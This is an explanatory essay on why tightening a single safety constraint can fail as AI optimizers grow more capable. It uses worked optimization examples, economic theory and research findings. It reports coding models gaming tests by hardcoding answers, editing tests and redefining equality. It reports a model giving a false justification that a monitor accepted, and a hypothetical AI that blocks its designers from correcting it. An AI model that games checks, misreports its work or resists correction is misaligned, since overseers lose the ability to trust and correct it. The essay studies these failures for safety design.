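# Why strengthening a single safety constraint can fail as capability grows

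## What does it mean to strengthen one safety constraint, and how can that fail?

A safety constraint is a limit that an AI system should respect no matter how much it would gain by crossing it. When a system crosses one, developers commonly strengthen that constraint by forbidding more, punishing violations more heavily or checking more often. This often works, but it can fail, and some failures become more likely as the system gets better at finding high-scoring options.

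A company asks a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs software with little supervision, to write a function. It supplies a file of tests, short programs that compare the function's output with the expected answer. The company accepts the work if the tests pass, and it forbids the agent to edit the test file. The agent can still pass without solving the problem by writing a function that recognises the inputs in the test file and returns the expected answers only for those inputs. This is called hardcoding or special-casing. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of behaviour, lists hardcoding outputs, modifying tests, and opening the file of expected answers to copy its contents as separate illegitimate ways to pass.

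### Optimizers, constraints and proxies

An optimizer is any process that searches for options that score high on some objective. The coding agent, the controller of a chemical plant, and natural selection are all optimizers. An optimizer's capability is how much it can reach or find.

Each option $x$ (here, a finished set of edits) has a score $r(x)$, such as the number of tests passed. A constraint has the form $g_i(x) \le b_i$, where $g_i$ measures something the company wants to keep low and $b_i$ is the limit. A system's constraint set contains all the constraints in force on it, and the feasible set contains the options that satisfy all of them. The optimizer searches the feasible set for the option with the highest $r(x)$. If the only constraint is "no changed lines in the test file", the feasible set contains honest solutions, broken solutions and hardcoded ones.

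A constraint is binding when relaxing it would raise the best achievable score, by an amount called its shadow price. Suppose the problem is too hard for the agent to solve honestly, and the agent has not yet found hardcoding. Editing the tests would then gain points, so the ban on editing them is binding. Once the agent finds hardcoding, it can get a full score without editing the tests, so the ban stops binding and making it stricter changes nothing. Nocedal and Wright's textbook chapter *Theory of Constrained Optimization* uses a slightly weaker notion, calling an inequality constraint "active" at a feasible point when it holds with exact equality, whether or not relaxing it would improve the score.

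Real systems mix the two kinds. *CAPO* (2026) presents a method for tuning an agent's prompt under several constraints at once. One of its experiments used nine constraints, each with a weight that adjusted automatically. The agent easily met the limits on conversation turns and delay, and their weights settled near zero. It kept breaking the limits on tool use and verbosity, and those weights stayed large.

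A passed test is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the working software the company wants. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that every check anyone can build for a coding agent is only a proxy for human intent. Hardcoding is an example of reward hacking, which Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) define in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* as high reward on a proxy without the outcome the designers intended.

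Constraints are usually proxies too. "No changed lines in the test file" stands in for "do not cheat on the tests", but a hardcoded solution meets that constraint and still cheats. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) defines outputs that pass a learned safety filter separately from outputs that are truly safe. It uses the term "safety hacking" for cases where a procedure returns an unsafe output that passes the filter.

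### What strengthening can mean

The word covers at least four operations:

- A tighter threshold lowers $b_i$. A company that let the agent change five lines of the test file, to fix typing errors, cuts the allowance to zero.
- A larger penalty leaves the limit where it was and makes crossing it cost more.
- Better enforcement makes a breach easier to catch, or impossible. The company makes the test file read-only.
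- A wider definition changes $g_i$ so that more conduct counts as a breach. The company forbids "writing code whose purpose is to pass particular tests".

For an optimizer that weighs expected gains, a penalty $k$ applied with detection probability $p$ is equivalent to a certain penalty of $pk$, so doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the detection rate. Making the file read-only removes the option to edit it instead of penalizing edits. Of the four operations, only widening the definition lowers the score of a hardcoded solution, because the other three act only on edits to the file.

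Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, tried several of these on language models. They altered the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification, so that a model could pass only by cheating, and they varied the instructions. The loosest version told the model to implement the function, pass all tests and leave the tests unmodified. The strictest told it to stop and explain if it found flawed tests, and not to shape its code around them. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 92% of one set of tasks under the loosest wording and on 1% under the strictest. But the strictest wording made three changes at once: it extended the ban to hardcoding, dropped the order to pass every test, and gave the model a permitted way to finish. Comparing the two extremes therefore cannot show how much of the drop came from the wider ban and how much from each of the other changes.

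### Three ways to fail

**Displacement** occurs when restricting one channel of harm increases harm through another. The company makes its test file read-only, and the agent stops editing it. The agent then hardcodes answers more often, so the number of fake passes hardly changes.

Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only, which worked well against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 because it mostly cheated by editing them. The change did not eliminate special-casing or a subtler method, in which the model redefines "equal" so that any comparison with the expected answer returns true. This is evidence that other channels stayed open. Showing displacement, where the use of an open channel grows after another closes, would require counting the use of each channel before and after the change.

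Strengthening one constraint can cause a **loss of joint feasibility**, meaning that no available action satisfies all the constraints at once. For example, a company might require its agent to follow the specification, leave the tests alone and pass at least 90% of them. If one test in twenty contradicts the specification, the agent can still meet all three requirements, but not after the company raises the pass mark to 100%.

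In the textbook chapter *Convex optimization problems*, Boyd and Vandenberghe call a problem infeasible when nothing satisfies all its constraints. A mathematician can stop there, but an agent has to do something, so it will break at least one requirement. Which one it breaks may depend on the strength of each. Some tasks in *ImpossibleBench* are infeasible by construction, such as those with one test asserting that $f(2)=4$ and another that $f(2)=5$. When Zhong and colleagues gave the models an honest alternative, letting them stop and flag such a task for a human, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 cheated far less, though Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.

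A designer can also ensure in advance that all the constraints can be satisfied together. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, contains a short list of hard constraints, such as never assisting a bioweapons attack. These restrict only Claude's own actions and never require it to bring something about, so Claude can satisfy all of them at once by refusing. Adding a constraint such as "always complete the task" would remove that guarantee. Anthropic also acknowledges that refusal can conflict with its other aims for Claude, and that overcautious refusals have serious downsides.

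**Common-cause failure** occurs when one condition defeats several safeguards at once. For example, a company might add two models to review an AI agent's code changes, with both judging each change partly by the agent's explanation. A plausible but false explanation gets past both, and running either reviewer twice as often does not help.

The example goes only slightly beyond what Zhong and colleagues observed when Claude Opus 4.1 described code as "backward compatibility" although it contradicted the specification, and a monitoring model accepted the explanation. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how shared weaknesses can make combined safeguards less effective. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and harm requires all ten to fail, the chance of harm is $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion, when their failures are independent. If the failures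 always coincide, the chance is 10%, the same as with a single safeguard. Developers increasingly combine safeguards in this way, an approach called defence-in-depth, according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025). How strongly the failures of real safeguards are correlated is mostly unknown. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven possible failure conditions and concluded that the techniques share many of them, but they relied on argument rather than measured failure rates.

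These failures need different repairs, and the repairs can interfere with each other. A company can counter displacement by restricting the channel that stayed open, but each added restriction at best leaves the feasible set unchanged and otherwise shrinks it, bringing it closer to empty. If the company adds another reviewer of the same kind, that reviewer may share the weakness of the existing ones.

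### Three senses of capability

Whether failures grow with capability depends on whether "capability" means skill, search budget or available resources. Skill is how well the optimizer finds and carries out a plan. For example, a better programmer knows how to redefine equality. Search budget is how many options the optimizer can try. Available resources are the tools, permissions and information it can use, such as write access to a folder or a network connection.

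*ImpossibleBench* has evidence on how skill, search budget and tools each affect cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, but the newer and more capable Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Developers also train their models differently, so comparing models cannot isolate the effect of skill. The comparison for search budget is cleaner because the same models were tested in both conditions. Allowing several submissions, with feedback on failed tests, raised both honest passes and cheating by a few percentage points, though this may partly reflect the information in the feedback rather than the extra tries. Richer tools raised cheating on software-repair tasks, but the results on self-contained programming puzzles were less clear.

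Wachi and colleagues isolate the effect of search budget more fully. Their procedure draws $N$ responses from a model, discards those that a safety filter rejects, and returns the one that a separate reward model scores highest. Suppose that 1% of draws are unsafe responses that pass the filter and outscore every safe response the model could give. The procedure returns an unsafe response if it draws at least one of these. The probability of this is $1 - 0.99^N$, or about 63% for 100 draws and 99% for 500, even though the filter's accuracy on each response stays the same. The proof assumes independent draws from a fixed model, so it does not cover a system that learns from each rejection, and it does not directly address skill or tools.

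### Two readings of "safety is a joint property"

One answer to these failures is that developers should judge the safety of a whole set of constraints at once, because safety depends on how the constraints work together. This claim can be read in a trivial sense or a substantive one.

On the trivial reading, a system is safe only if every safety requirement holds. An agent that never touches its tests but publishes the company's passwords is not safe. The claim is true by definition, so no experiment could support or refute it. It also gives no reason to study constraints together, since a developer could check unrelated requirements just as well one at a time.

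On the substantive reading, the effect of strengthening one constraint depends on how strong the others are, so judging constraints one at a time is misleading. Let $H(a,b)$ be the total rate of harm when constraint A has strength $a$ and constraint B has strength $b$, with 0 for weak and 1 for strong. Strengthening A changes harm by $H(1,0)-H(0,0)$ when B is weak and by $H(1,1)-H(0,1)$ when B is strong. The substantive reading predicts that these two changes differ enough to affect a decision. For example, making a test file read-only might not reduce harm at all while hardcoding goes unchecked, but might reduce it a lot once a reviewer catches hardcoding.

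A difference between the two numbers is weak support by itself. If strengthening A cuts harm from 20% to 10% in one setting and from 4% to 2% in the other, the drops are unequal, but A halves the harm both times, and a developer who tested A alone would have drawn the right conclusion. Cases where the benefit disappears or A increases harm are much stronger evidence. Measuring these effects requires an experiment that tests the constraints in every combination. Gomez (2026) used a two-by-two design of this kind in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* to separate the effect of a reporting tool from that of a written policy.

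Evidence that a system failed when one of its constraints failed supports only the trivial reading. Some results come close to supporting the substantive reading but don't quite do so. Wachi and colleagues kept the same candidate responses, safety filter and safety labels, and changed only the reward model that ranks the responses the filter lets through. With one reward model, the share of unsafe selections rose from 9.1% with one draw to 13.4% with 256. With another, it fell to 6.8%. So the filter's accuracy alone does not predict how safe the pipeline is. But they changed the objective rather than a second constraint, and they did not strengthen the filter.

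*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports a more relevant experiment on steering vectors, which are directions that developers add to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. Training a vector to strengthen refusal of harmful requests at first made the model refuse more harmless ones too, because the two kinds of refusal partly share a mechanism. The training procedure corrected this over the first 150 steps by increasing the weight on the limit against needless refusals. After that, it could strengthen refusal only as far as the other limits permitted. The requirements interacted, though mildly, and the procedure handled this because it enforced all the limits together.

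Several observations would count against the substantive reading:

- Strengthening one constraint cuts total harm by about the same proportion whatever the state of the others, and goes on doing so as capability grows.
- Tests of single constraints correctly predict how the full set performs.
- Closing one channel leaves the others as they were, or reduces their use as well, as might happen if a model trained out of one exploit became more honest in general.
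- Different safeguards fail together no more often than chance would have it.

A single constraint would count too if it held against increasingly strong optimizers while everything else stayed weak. Hiding the tests altogether comes close to this. Zhong and colleagues found that it cut successful cheating to near zero, because both editing and hardcoding depend on access to the tests, but it also lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks.

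All of these observations need a measure of harm that is independent of the constraint being tested. While training a coding model, the Qwen Team penalised runs that matched a list of suspicious patterns, and the share of runs counted as hacks fell from 37.8% to 1.3%. But the team used the same list to count hacks, so the figure would not have included shortcuts missing from the list. The team also had a reviewing agent search samples of runs for new shortcuts and add them to the list, which makes a large, undetected shift to other shortcuts less likely but does not rule it out.

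## Why does tightening one limit send a stronger optimizer elsewhere?

Displacement follows from ordinary maximization when two activities share one budget and only one of them has a limit, so it does not require cunning or concealment.

Suppose an online shop runs a marketing agent that can send each customer up to $\kappa$ messages a week, made up of $x$ emails and $y$ phone notifications. An email brings in 3 dollars on average and a notification 2 dollars, so the agent maximizes

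$$3x + 2y \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + y \le \kappa, \quad x, y \ge 0.$$

Customers tolerate up to four emails and six notifications a week, and exceeding either limit is harassment. With $x$ emails and $y$ notifications, the true safety conditions are $x \le 4$ and $y \le 6$. But the shop has heard complaints only about emails, so it enforces a cap $x \le c$ and leaves notifications unlimited. The budget $\kappa$ is the agent's capability, meaning its available resources.

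### One cap on two routes

Emails earn more, so the agent sends as many as the cap allows and spends the rest of its budget on notifications. Once $\kappa$ exceeds $c$, it sends $x = c$ emails and $y = \kappa - c$ notifications. If $c$ is 4 or less, the emails are always safe, and the notifications are safe as long as $\kappa \le 6 + c$.

A cap of four emails therefore works up to $\kappa = 10$. A cap of two works only up to $\kappa = 8$, and a complete ban only up to $\kappa = 6$, because the optimizer replaces every forbidden email with a notification.

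| Enforced limits | $\kappa = 6$ | $\kappa = 9$ | $\kappa = 12$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 emails, 0 notifications: unsafe | 9 and 0: unsafe | 12 and 0: unsafe |
| $x \le 4$ | 4 and 2: safe | 4 and 5: safe | 4 and 8: unsafe |
| $x \le 2$ | 2 and 4: safe | 2 and 7: unsafe | 2 and 10: unsafe |
| $x \le 4$ and $y \le 6$ | 4 and 2: safe | 4 and 5: safe | 4 and 6: safe |

The first cap is worth having, since an agent with no cap becomes unsafe above $\kappa = 4$. Tightening a cap that is already at the safe level causes the problem. A shop that tested both caps at $\kappa = 6$ would find both safe and might choose the tighter one for its extra margin, but only the looser cap is still safe at $\kappa = 9$.

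The result depends on the shared budget. If the agent had separate allowances of $\kappa$ emails and $\kappa$ notifications, it would send $\kappa$ notifications whatever the email cap, so tightening the cap would neither help nor do harm. The result also depends on notifications continuing to get responses. If customers stopped responding after the fifth notification, and the agent sent only messages that got a response, the cap of four emails would be safe at every $\kappa$.

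### What a second cap does to the first

If the shop also enforces $y \le 6$, an agent with a budget above 10 sends four emails and six notifications and leaves the rest of its budget unused. The outcome stays safe no matter how large $\kappa$ grows.

The two caps interact strongly. Suppose $\kappa = 12$ and every message above its channel's safe level counts as harm. With no caps, the agent sends 12 emails, so the harm is 8. The notification cap alone leaves the harm at 8, because the agent was not sending notifications. The email cap alone reduces it to 2, and both caps together reduce it to 0. A shop that tested the notification cap alone would conclude that it was worthless. The effect of tightening the email cap from four to two also depends on the notification cap. Harm doubles from 2 to 4 if notifications are unlimited but stays at 0 if they are capped.

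The drawback of adding a notification cap is that it raises the shadow price of the email cap, which is the amount the agent gains when that cap is relaxed by one email. While notifications are unlimited, one more email earns 3 dollars but replaces a notification that would have earned 2, so the agent gains 1 dollar. With both caps in force and a budget of at least 11 messages, the agent has messages to spare, so one more email replaces nothing and gains the full 3 dollars.

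This matters if the agent can break the email cap. Suppose the shop enforces it with an expected penalty of 2 dollars for each extra email, and $\kappa$ is 12. While notifications are unlimited, a fifth email earns 3 dollars, costs 2 in penalties and displaces a notification worth 2, so the agent stops at four. If the shop then blocks notifications above six, the agent has two messages left over. Each earns a net dollar as an email, so the agent sends six emails. The harassment has moved back to email although the email rule hasn't changed. To prevent this, the penalty now has to exceed 3 dollars. Some training algorithms adjust penalties automatically, but a fixed penalty that was high enough while the other route was open can be too low after it closes. A test on a weaker agent would not reveal this, because below $\kappa = 10$ the notification cap does not bind and an extra email still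 gains only 1 dollar before the penalty.

### When the routes work only together

Now suppose each email contains an offer and each notification contains the code to redeem it. Unpaired messages earn nothing, so the score is $\min(x, y)$. Assume also that the agent makes no effort that doesn't raise its score.

A single cap of four emails now also holds notifications to four at every $\kappa$. Tightening the cap to two lowers both to two. Similarly, the scarcest nutrient limits growth in ecology. The cap keeps both safe only if it is at or below the lower of the two safe levels. If the shop capped only notifications, at six, the agent would send more than four emails once its budget passed 8.

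Whether one cap is enough therefore depends on whether the routes are substitutes or complements. With complements, a second cap can reduce the first cap's shadow price to zero, so that breaking the first cap gains nothing. If the shop allows four emails and has budget to spare, a fifth email would complete a fifth pair and gain 1. But if the shop also caps notifications at four, the fifth email has no code to go with it and gains nothing. With substitutes, the second cap raised the gain from breaking the first from 1 to 3.

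In the coding example, editing the tests and hardcoding the answers are substitutes, so a model blocked from doing one can switch to the other. Access to the tests is a complement to both because each requires it, so hiding the tests blocks both.

This result depends heavily on the assumption about effort without gain. If an unpaired notification earns even one cent, the agent spends its whole remaining budget on notifications after the fourth pair, and the cap fails above $\kappa = 10$ just as before. If each message instead cost one cent, the outcome would stay safe. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves a related result about small errors in an objective. In its main example, a proxy gives a small reward for reaching an instrumental goal, which is valuable only as a step towards the final goal. The policy with the highest average proxy reward then stays at the instrumental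 goal.

### Attributes missing from the objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a much more general theorem than the messages example, which has only two activities and convenient numbers. In the paper's model, the world is described by $L$ attributes that people value, such as a video site's advertising revenue and the well-being of its community. Human utility $U$ rises with every attribute. A resource constraint $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute, forces trade-offs among them. The AI system maximizes a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes.

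Their first theorem shows that if this process converges, every omitted attribute falls to its minimum. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so it would not yet have reached the optimum.

This alone does not imply disaster. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a recommender system has four attributes. Utility is the sum of the attributes, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The best allocation gives each attribute 5, for a utility of 20. If no attribute can fall below zero and the proxy adds up only two of them, maximizing the proxy raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the others to zero. Utility is then about 14.1, a loss of about 29%.

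The second theorem adds two conditions for unlimited losses. The first is that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either infeasible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of feasible states with utility at least $u$ is compact for every $u$.) The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. For any level of utility, however low, full optimization of the proxy ends below that level if the attribute's floor is low enough. A reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), in the reviews published by NeurIPS, summarised this as an optimal agent doing arbitrarily badly if some area of the space is arbitrarily bad.

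Capability matters here because of the assumption that the system eventually drives its proxy to the highest achievable value. As capability grows, the resources stay fixed, but the system searches more thoroughly for ways to use them. A weaker optimizer that stops early may do good, as in the recommender example, where true utility rises before it falls.

The theorem is about an objective that omits attributes, and although the shop's rulebook omits a limit instead, the mechanism is the same: the optimizer gains by giving up something that its instructions do not protect. The remedies carry over too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the system must hold every omitted attribute constant, and the proxy values the rest correctly, any gain in proxy utility is also a gain in true utility. The shop could apply this by forbidding any increase in notifications when it tightens the email cap.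 This is difficult in general because a designer has to protect attributes that nobody has listed.

Their other remedy is to keep updating the proxy. At each update, the designer includes the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resources. This guarantees improvement near the current state, provided the system lowers omitted attributes only when that frees resources for the others. But the system must stay within that range until the next update, so greater speed is a risk even if the search is no more thorough. The designer must also remain able to change the proxy.

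Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that naming every attribute people value might not solve the problem. They address Neth's objection that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had considered too narrow a class of proxies. The proxies they study increase with every valued attribute but may trade attributes off at the wrong rates. For example, a restaurant agent's proxy may include both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, yet give meals so much weight that the agent sacrifices satisfaction completely.

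The theorem applies when the attributes are bounded. An allocation is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. If people value some efficient allocation at or below a level $\eta$, then there is a proxy that increases with every attribute and, when fully optimized, leads to a human value of at most $\eta$. Otherwise, no such proxy exists.

Hard limits avoid this problem. With $x \le 4$ and $y \le 6$ both enforced, the agent cannot harass customers even if it badly misjudges how much an email is worth relative to a notification. The designer needs to set the right thresholds instead of the right exchange rates. The limits must also be unbreakable, because exchange rates would matter again if the agent could exceed a limit by accepting a penalty.

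### Agents with several tasks

Economists met the problem earlier, in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered an employer who can measure only some of a worker's tasks. Their example is a teacher who teaches both basic skills, which tests measure, and higher-order thinking, which they do not. Let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and let $C$ be the teacher's private cost of effort, with subscripts for its derivatives. If the teacher puts some effort into both, the best bonus rate for test results is

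$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\, C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma_1^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}.$$

The denominator reduces the bonus when the teacher dislikes risk ($r$) and the tests are noisy ($\sigma_1^2$). Before that reduction, the bonus should equal the numerator, which is the value of the measured work minus the value of the work it displaces. The ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is how much effort the teacher withdraws from higher-order thinking for each extra unit spent on basic skills.

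Suppose $B_1 = 3$ and $B_2 = 2$, and ignore risk. If each extra unit of measured effort displaces half a unit of effort on the other task, the best rate is 2. If the tasks are complements and it adds half a unit instead, the best rate is 4. If it displaces two units, the best rate is $-1$, so the employer should discourage the measured task even though it is valuable.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that it is sometimes best to offer no incentive pay. In their example, a homeowner can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not their attention to detail. They assume that the job is worthless without attention to detail, that the contractor can shift effort freely between the two, and that the contractor will do some work for a fixed wage. Any bonus for punctuality would then draw all the effort away from detail, so a fixed wage is best.

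They also treat restrictions as a tool. An employer who cannot measure the main job well may do better to ban some personal activities during working hours. In this model, a worker banned from one activity spends the freed time on the employer's task rather than on other personal activities, because the main job pays a constant rate for each extra hour, while each extra hour of a personal activity is worth less to the worker than the last. The worker was already doing every permitted activity up to the point where another hour of it was worth no more than an hour of work.

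Restricting one route need not increase harm through another, because a harmless activity may absorb the freed effort. Suppose the marketing agent can also answer customers' questions, which earns 2.50 dollars per reply and draws on the same budget. With emails capped at four, the agent spends the rest of its budget on replies and sends no notifications, so the cap is safe at every $\kappa$. If replies earn only 1.50 dollars, the agent sends notifications first, and the cap again fails when $\kappa$ is above 10. If replies earn 2.50 dollars but customers ask only five questions a week, the cap fails when $\kappa$ is above 15. A well-paid legitimate alternative can therefore replace a second cap, but only until demand for it runs out.

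The agent in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model chooses its efforts once and does not grow more capable. Strengthening one incentive draws effort away from other tasks because the tasks compete for the agent's attention. If effort on one task made effort on the others neither harder nor easier, and the errors in measuring the tasks were independent, the employer could set each incentive separately.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes specifying rewards for AI as a closely related problem. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to AI directly. In their model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among many dimensions of quality, but its evaluators measure only some of them, so the agent gives those extra weight. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort into the unmeasured dimensions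 than the designer would want, and usually puts in less, so total quality falls short of the best possible.

That result is about neglect. In their model, a larger budget increases effort on both measured and unmeasured dimensions, so an agent that is more capable in this sense does better work, though still not the best it could. The model doesn't cover cases like the seventh notification, where doing more of an activity causes damage.

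Their argument that the problem grows is based on tools instead. Each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If all pairs interact, 10 tools give 55 dimensions and 100 tools give 5,050. With five checks per tool, evaluators would cover 91% of the dimensions for 10 tools and 10% for 100. As tools are added, coverage approaches zero if the number of checks grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. The argument assumes that a constant share of pairs interact. If each tool interacted with only a few others, the number of dimensions could grow in proportion to the number of tools, and evaluators could keep up.

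Wang and Huang infer that distortion grows as coverage falls, but their first result shows only that partial measurement causes a loss, not that less measurement causes a larger one. Their own model contains counterexamples. Take 100 equally valuable dimensions, with quality equal to the square root of effort and behaviour driven half by evaluation and half by the true objective. With equal reward weights, measuring 50 dimensions loses about 5% of the achievable quality, while measuring only one loses about 0.5%, because so little measurement diverts little effort. The inference would need a further assumption, such as the reward on each measured dimension growing as the share of measured dimensions shrinks. Wang and Huang also conjecture that beyond some level of capability an agent would start to degrade the evaluation system itself.

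### The theory of the second best

The most general argument against judging limits one at a time is a 1956 economics theorem by Lipsey and Lancaster. An ideal competitive economy is efficient if a long list of conditions holds, such as every price matching the cost of producing one more unit. They showed that if one of these conditions can't be met, meeting the others is in general no longer best, and moving one of them closer to its ideal can make things worse.

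Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, retells an example from the original article. A small country produces good X and imports goods Y and Z. Its tariff on Z cannot change, and there is no tax on X. With no tariff on Z, the ideal tariff on Y would be zero. The fixed tariff makes people buy too little Z and too much X, and a tariff on Y can partly correct this or make it worse:

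- If people consume Y together with X, the best tariff on Y is higher than the one on Z, since it also reduces purchases of X.
- If Y is a substitute for both, the best tariff is positive but lower than the one on Z.
- If people consume Y together with Z, the best policy is to subsidise Y, which raises purchases of Z.

The right setting for one policy therefore depends on another policy that the government cannot change, and on which goods are substitutes or complements. The shop's unlimited notifications correspond to the fixed tariff. While they remain unlimited, the best email cap for an agent with a budget of 10 is four, and any stricter cap makes the outcome unsafe.

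The theorem shows that we can't presume that fixing one thing will help, because the effect depends on the case. It doesn't imply that such a fix usually does harm. The theorem also doesn't involve capability, so applying it to stronger optimizers requires a further assumption that capability opens new uncontrolled routes or makes existing ones more rewarding.

The conclusion does not hold when two parts of an economy are separable, meaning that they do not affect each other. A distortion in one then gives no reason to depart from the ideal in the other. Lipsey accepts this but knows of few, if any, demonstrated cases in real economies. AI developers may have more control over separability, since they can give two activities separate budgets or run them in separate systems.

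Economists disagree about how far the theorem should discourage single fixes. Ng argued in his theory of third best that meeting the ideal conditions one at a time is good policy under quite general circumstances. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, rejected this because the effect of any one change depends on its context. Ng replied in *Theory of third best* that useful piecemeal policies may exist if governments apply them appropriately. Lipsey also favours piecemeal improvements when people judge them in their specific setting, but he objects to general rules for making them.

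### Does more optimization always make a proxy worse?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a positive correlation between a proxy and a goal does not guarantee that maximizing the proxy maximizes the goal. It adds that this does not make every proxy harmful, or mean that stronger optimization always reduces performance on the goal. Recent theory thus supports a narrower claim than a literal reading of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Read literally, the law would mean that every limit or score based on a proxy eventually fails.

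Researchers have studied when Goodhart's law holds by looking at extreme errors. A proxy score can be written as true quality plus an error, so an optimizer that picks the highest score out of many options selects for both high quality and large error. Which matters more depends on their tails, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. Suppose true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the chance of an error larger than $t$ is $1/t^2$. Among a million options, the best true quality is about 5, while the largest error is around 1,000. The option with the highest score almost certainly has a huge error, and if errors are unrelated to quality, its true quality is about average.

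*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest proxy scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption, common in earlier work, that the error is independent of the goal. They show that when the goal and the error both have light tails, dependence between them does not change the kind of effect optimization has. They also construct an example with a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed error in which further optimization of the proxy lowers the goal.

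Here capability means search budget, and no resources move between activities. The tail matters much as the reward for notifications did. If the unintended route to a high score soon runs out, extra capability cannot get much more from it.

Cross and colleagues show that, in the worst case, a tiny error in a proxy for human values can lead a strong optimizer to the worst possible state. In a continuous, bounded world, they copy any human value function almost exactly but add a very narrow spike that gives the worst state the top score. The copy can pass any test that samples states at random and tolerates some small rate of disagreement. A weak optimizer will seldom land on the spike, but a strong enough one will. This proves only that such proxies exist. Cross and colleagues call their construction unnatural and do not estimate how often training would produce anything like it.

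In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) go much further, arguing that the harmful form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI because real errors are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome. Since nobody can tell in advance when further optimization will start to do harm, they want to limit how far developers optimize such systems.

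The marketing example supports part of this. Its breaking point is $6 + c$, but calculating that requires knowing that notifications are an alternative, that they are profitable, and that customers tolerate six, so a shop that had never thought about notifications could not do it. But being unable to locate a breaking point does not mean that one exists. With paired messages, or with unlimited well-paid questions to answer, the same email cap never fails. Which of these cases a real system resembles depends on the routes open to it and on the tails of its errors. The theorems don't determine either, so both must be measured.

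## If every discovered exploit is forbidden, does the search run out?

A developer who cannot list an optimizer's routes in advance can still forbid each bad one after it appears, a repair known as a patch. In the marketing example, the shop would cap notifications after the first complaints about them, and then cap whatever the agent turned to next. If $n$ bad options outscore the best acceptable one, and each patch removes at least one of them and adds none, the process ends after at most $n$ patches. It fails only if $n$ is too large to work through, or if new bad options keep becoming available to the optimizer.

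### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article in an online reference work that covers AI alignment, argues that patching is likely to fail in this way for advanced AI. Suppose designers add a penalty that covers an optimizer's best option, $X$. The next best option is often $X'$, the most similar option that escapes the penalty, because whatever made $X$ score well usually makes $X'$ score well too.

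Arbital's example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. It starts by telling jokes and helping people take out the garbage. After its programmers make it more capable, it begins planning to give people heroin. The programmers add a 100-point penalty for this, so it switches to cocaine. When they penalise every prohibited drug, it considers inventing a new one. Later it plans to pay humans to administer the heroin, and then to advertise it.

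In general, the designers respond to the bad optimum $X_i$ of a utility function $U_i$ by adding a penalty term $P_i$, which gives $U_{i+1} = U_i + P_i$. The new function has an acceptable optimum among the options the AI can currently think of. When the AI's capability (its skill or search budget) grows, it can think of more options, and the optimum moves to $X_{i+1}$, which closely resembles $X_i$ but lies just outside what the penalty covers. A test before that growth would find nothing wrong.

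Arbital's story ends badly because it adds the assumption that the AI eventually becomes able to stop its designers from editing it further. Without that assumption, the designers have to keep patching, but each exploit lasts only until they notice it.

### When the argument applies

Arbital lists three preconditions. First, the optimizer must be searching for whatever serves its goal, so that blocking one option does not remove the reason for choosing it. Second, the domain must be rich, meaning designers cannot be sure they have described every option similar to the one they blocked. Third, the designers must lack a complete specification of what they value in that domain.

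Tic-tac-toe fails the second precondition. A designer who wants to ban the centre square can inspect all nine squares and confirm that no other has the same strategic value. Chess is too large to check this way, but it fails the third precondition because a program can recognise a won position exactly. A program that searches well for checkmate drops bad moves by itself, so its designers do not have to ban them one by one.

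A related entry, *patch resistant*, uses the term for a difficulty that would reappear somewhere else after most simple fixes. It attributes most alleged cases either to the AI pursuing a step that helps with almost any goal or to the desired behaviour having no short description. A patch-resistant difficulty may still be solvable.

In the comments on Arbital's article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that maximizing an explicit goal while ruling out bad solutions one at a time looks "totally doomed". He therefore expected sensible developers to build something else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early alignment researcher, thought they might disagree about whether advanced systems will maximize anything over a rich space of options. Yudkowsky expected that even agents designed to do what an overseer would approve of would end up maximizing in this way. Their dispute is about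 the first precondition, which a developer could also weaken by limiting how hard a system optimizes.

### Could a system learn what the patches have in common?

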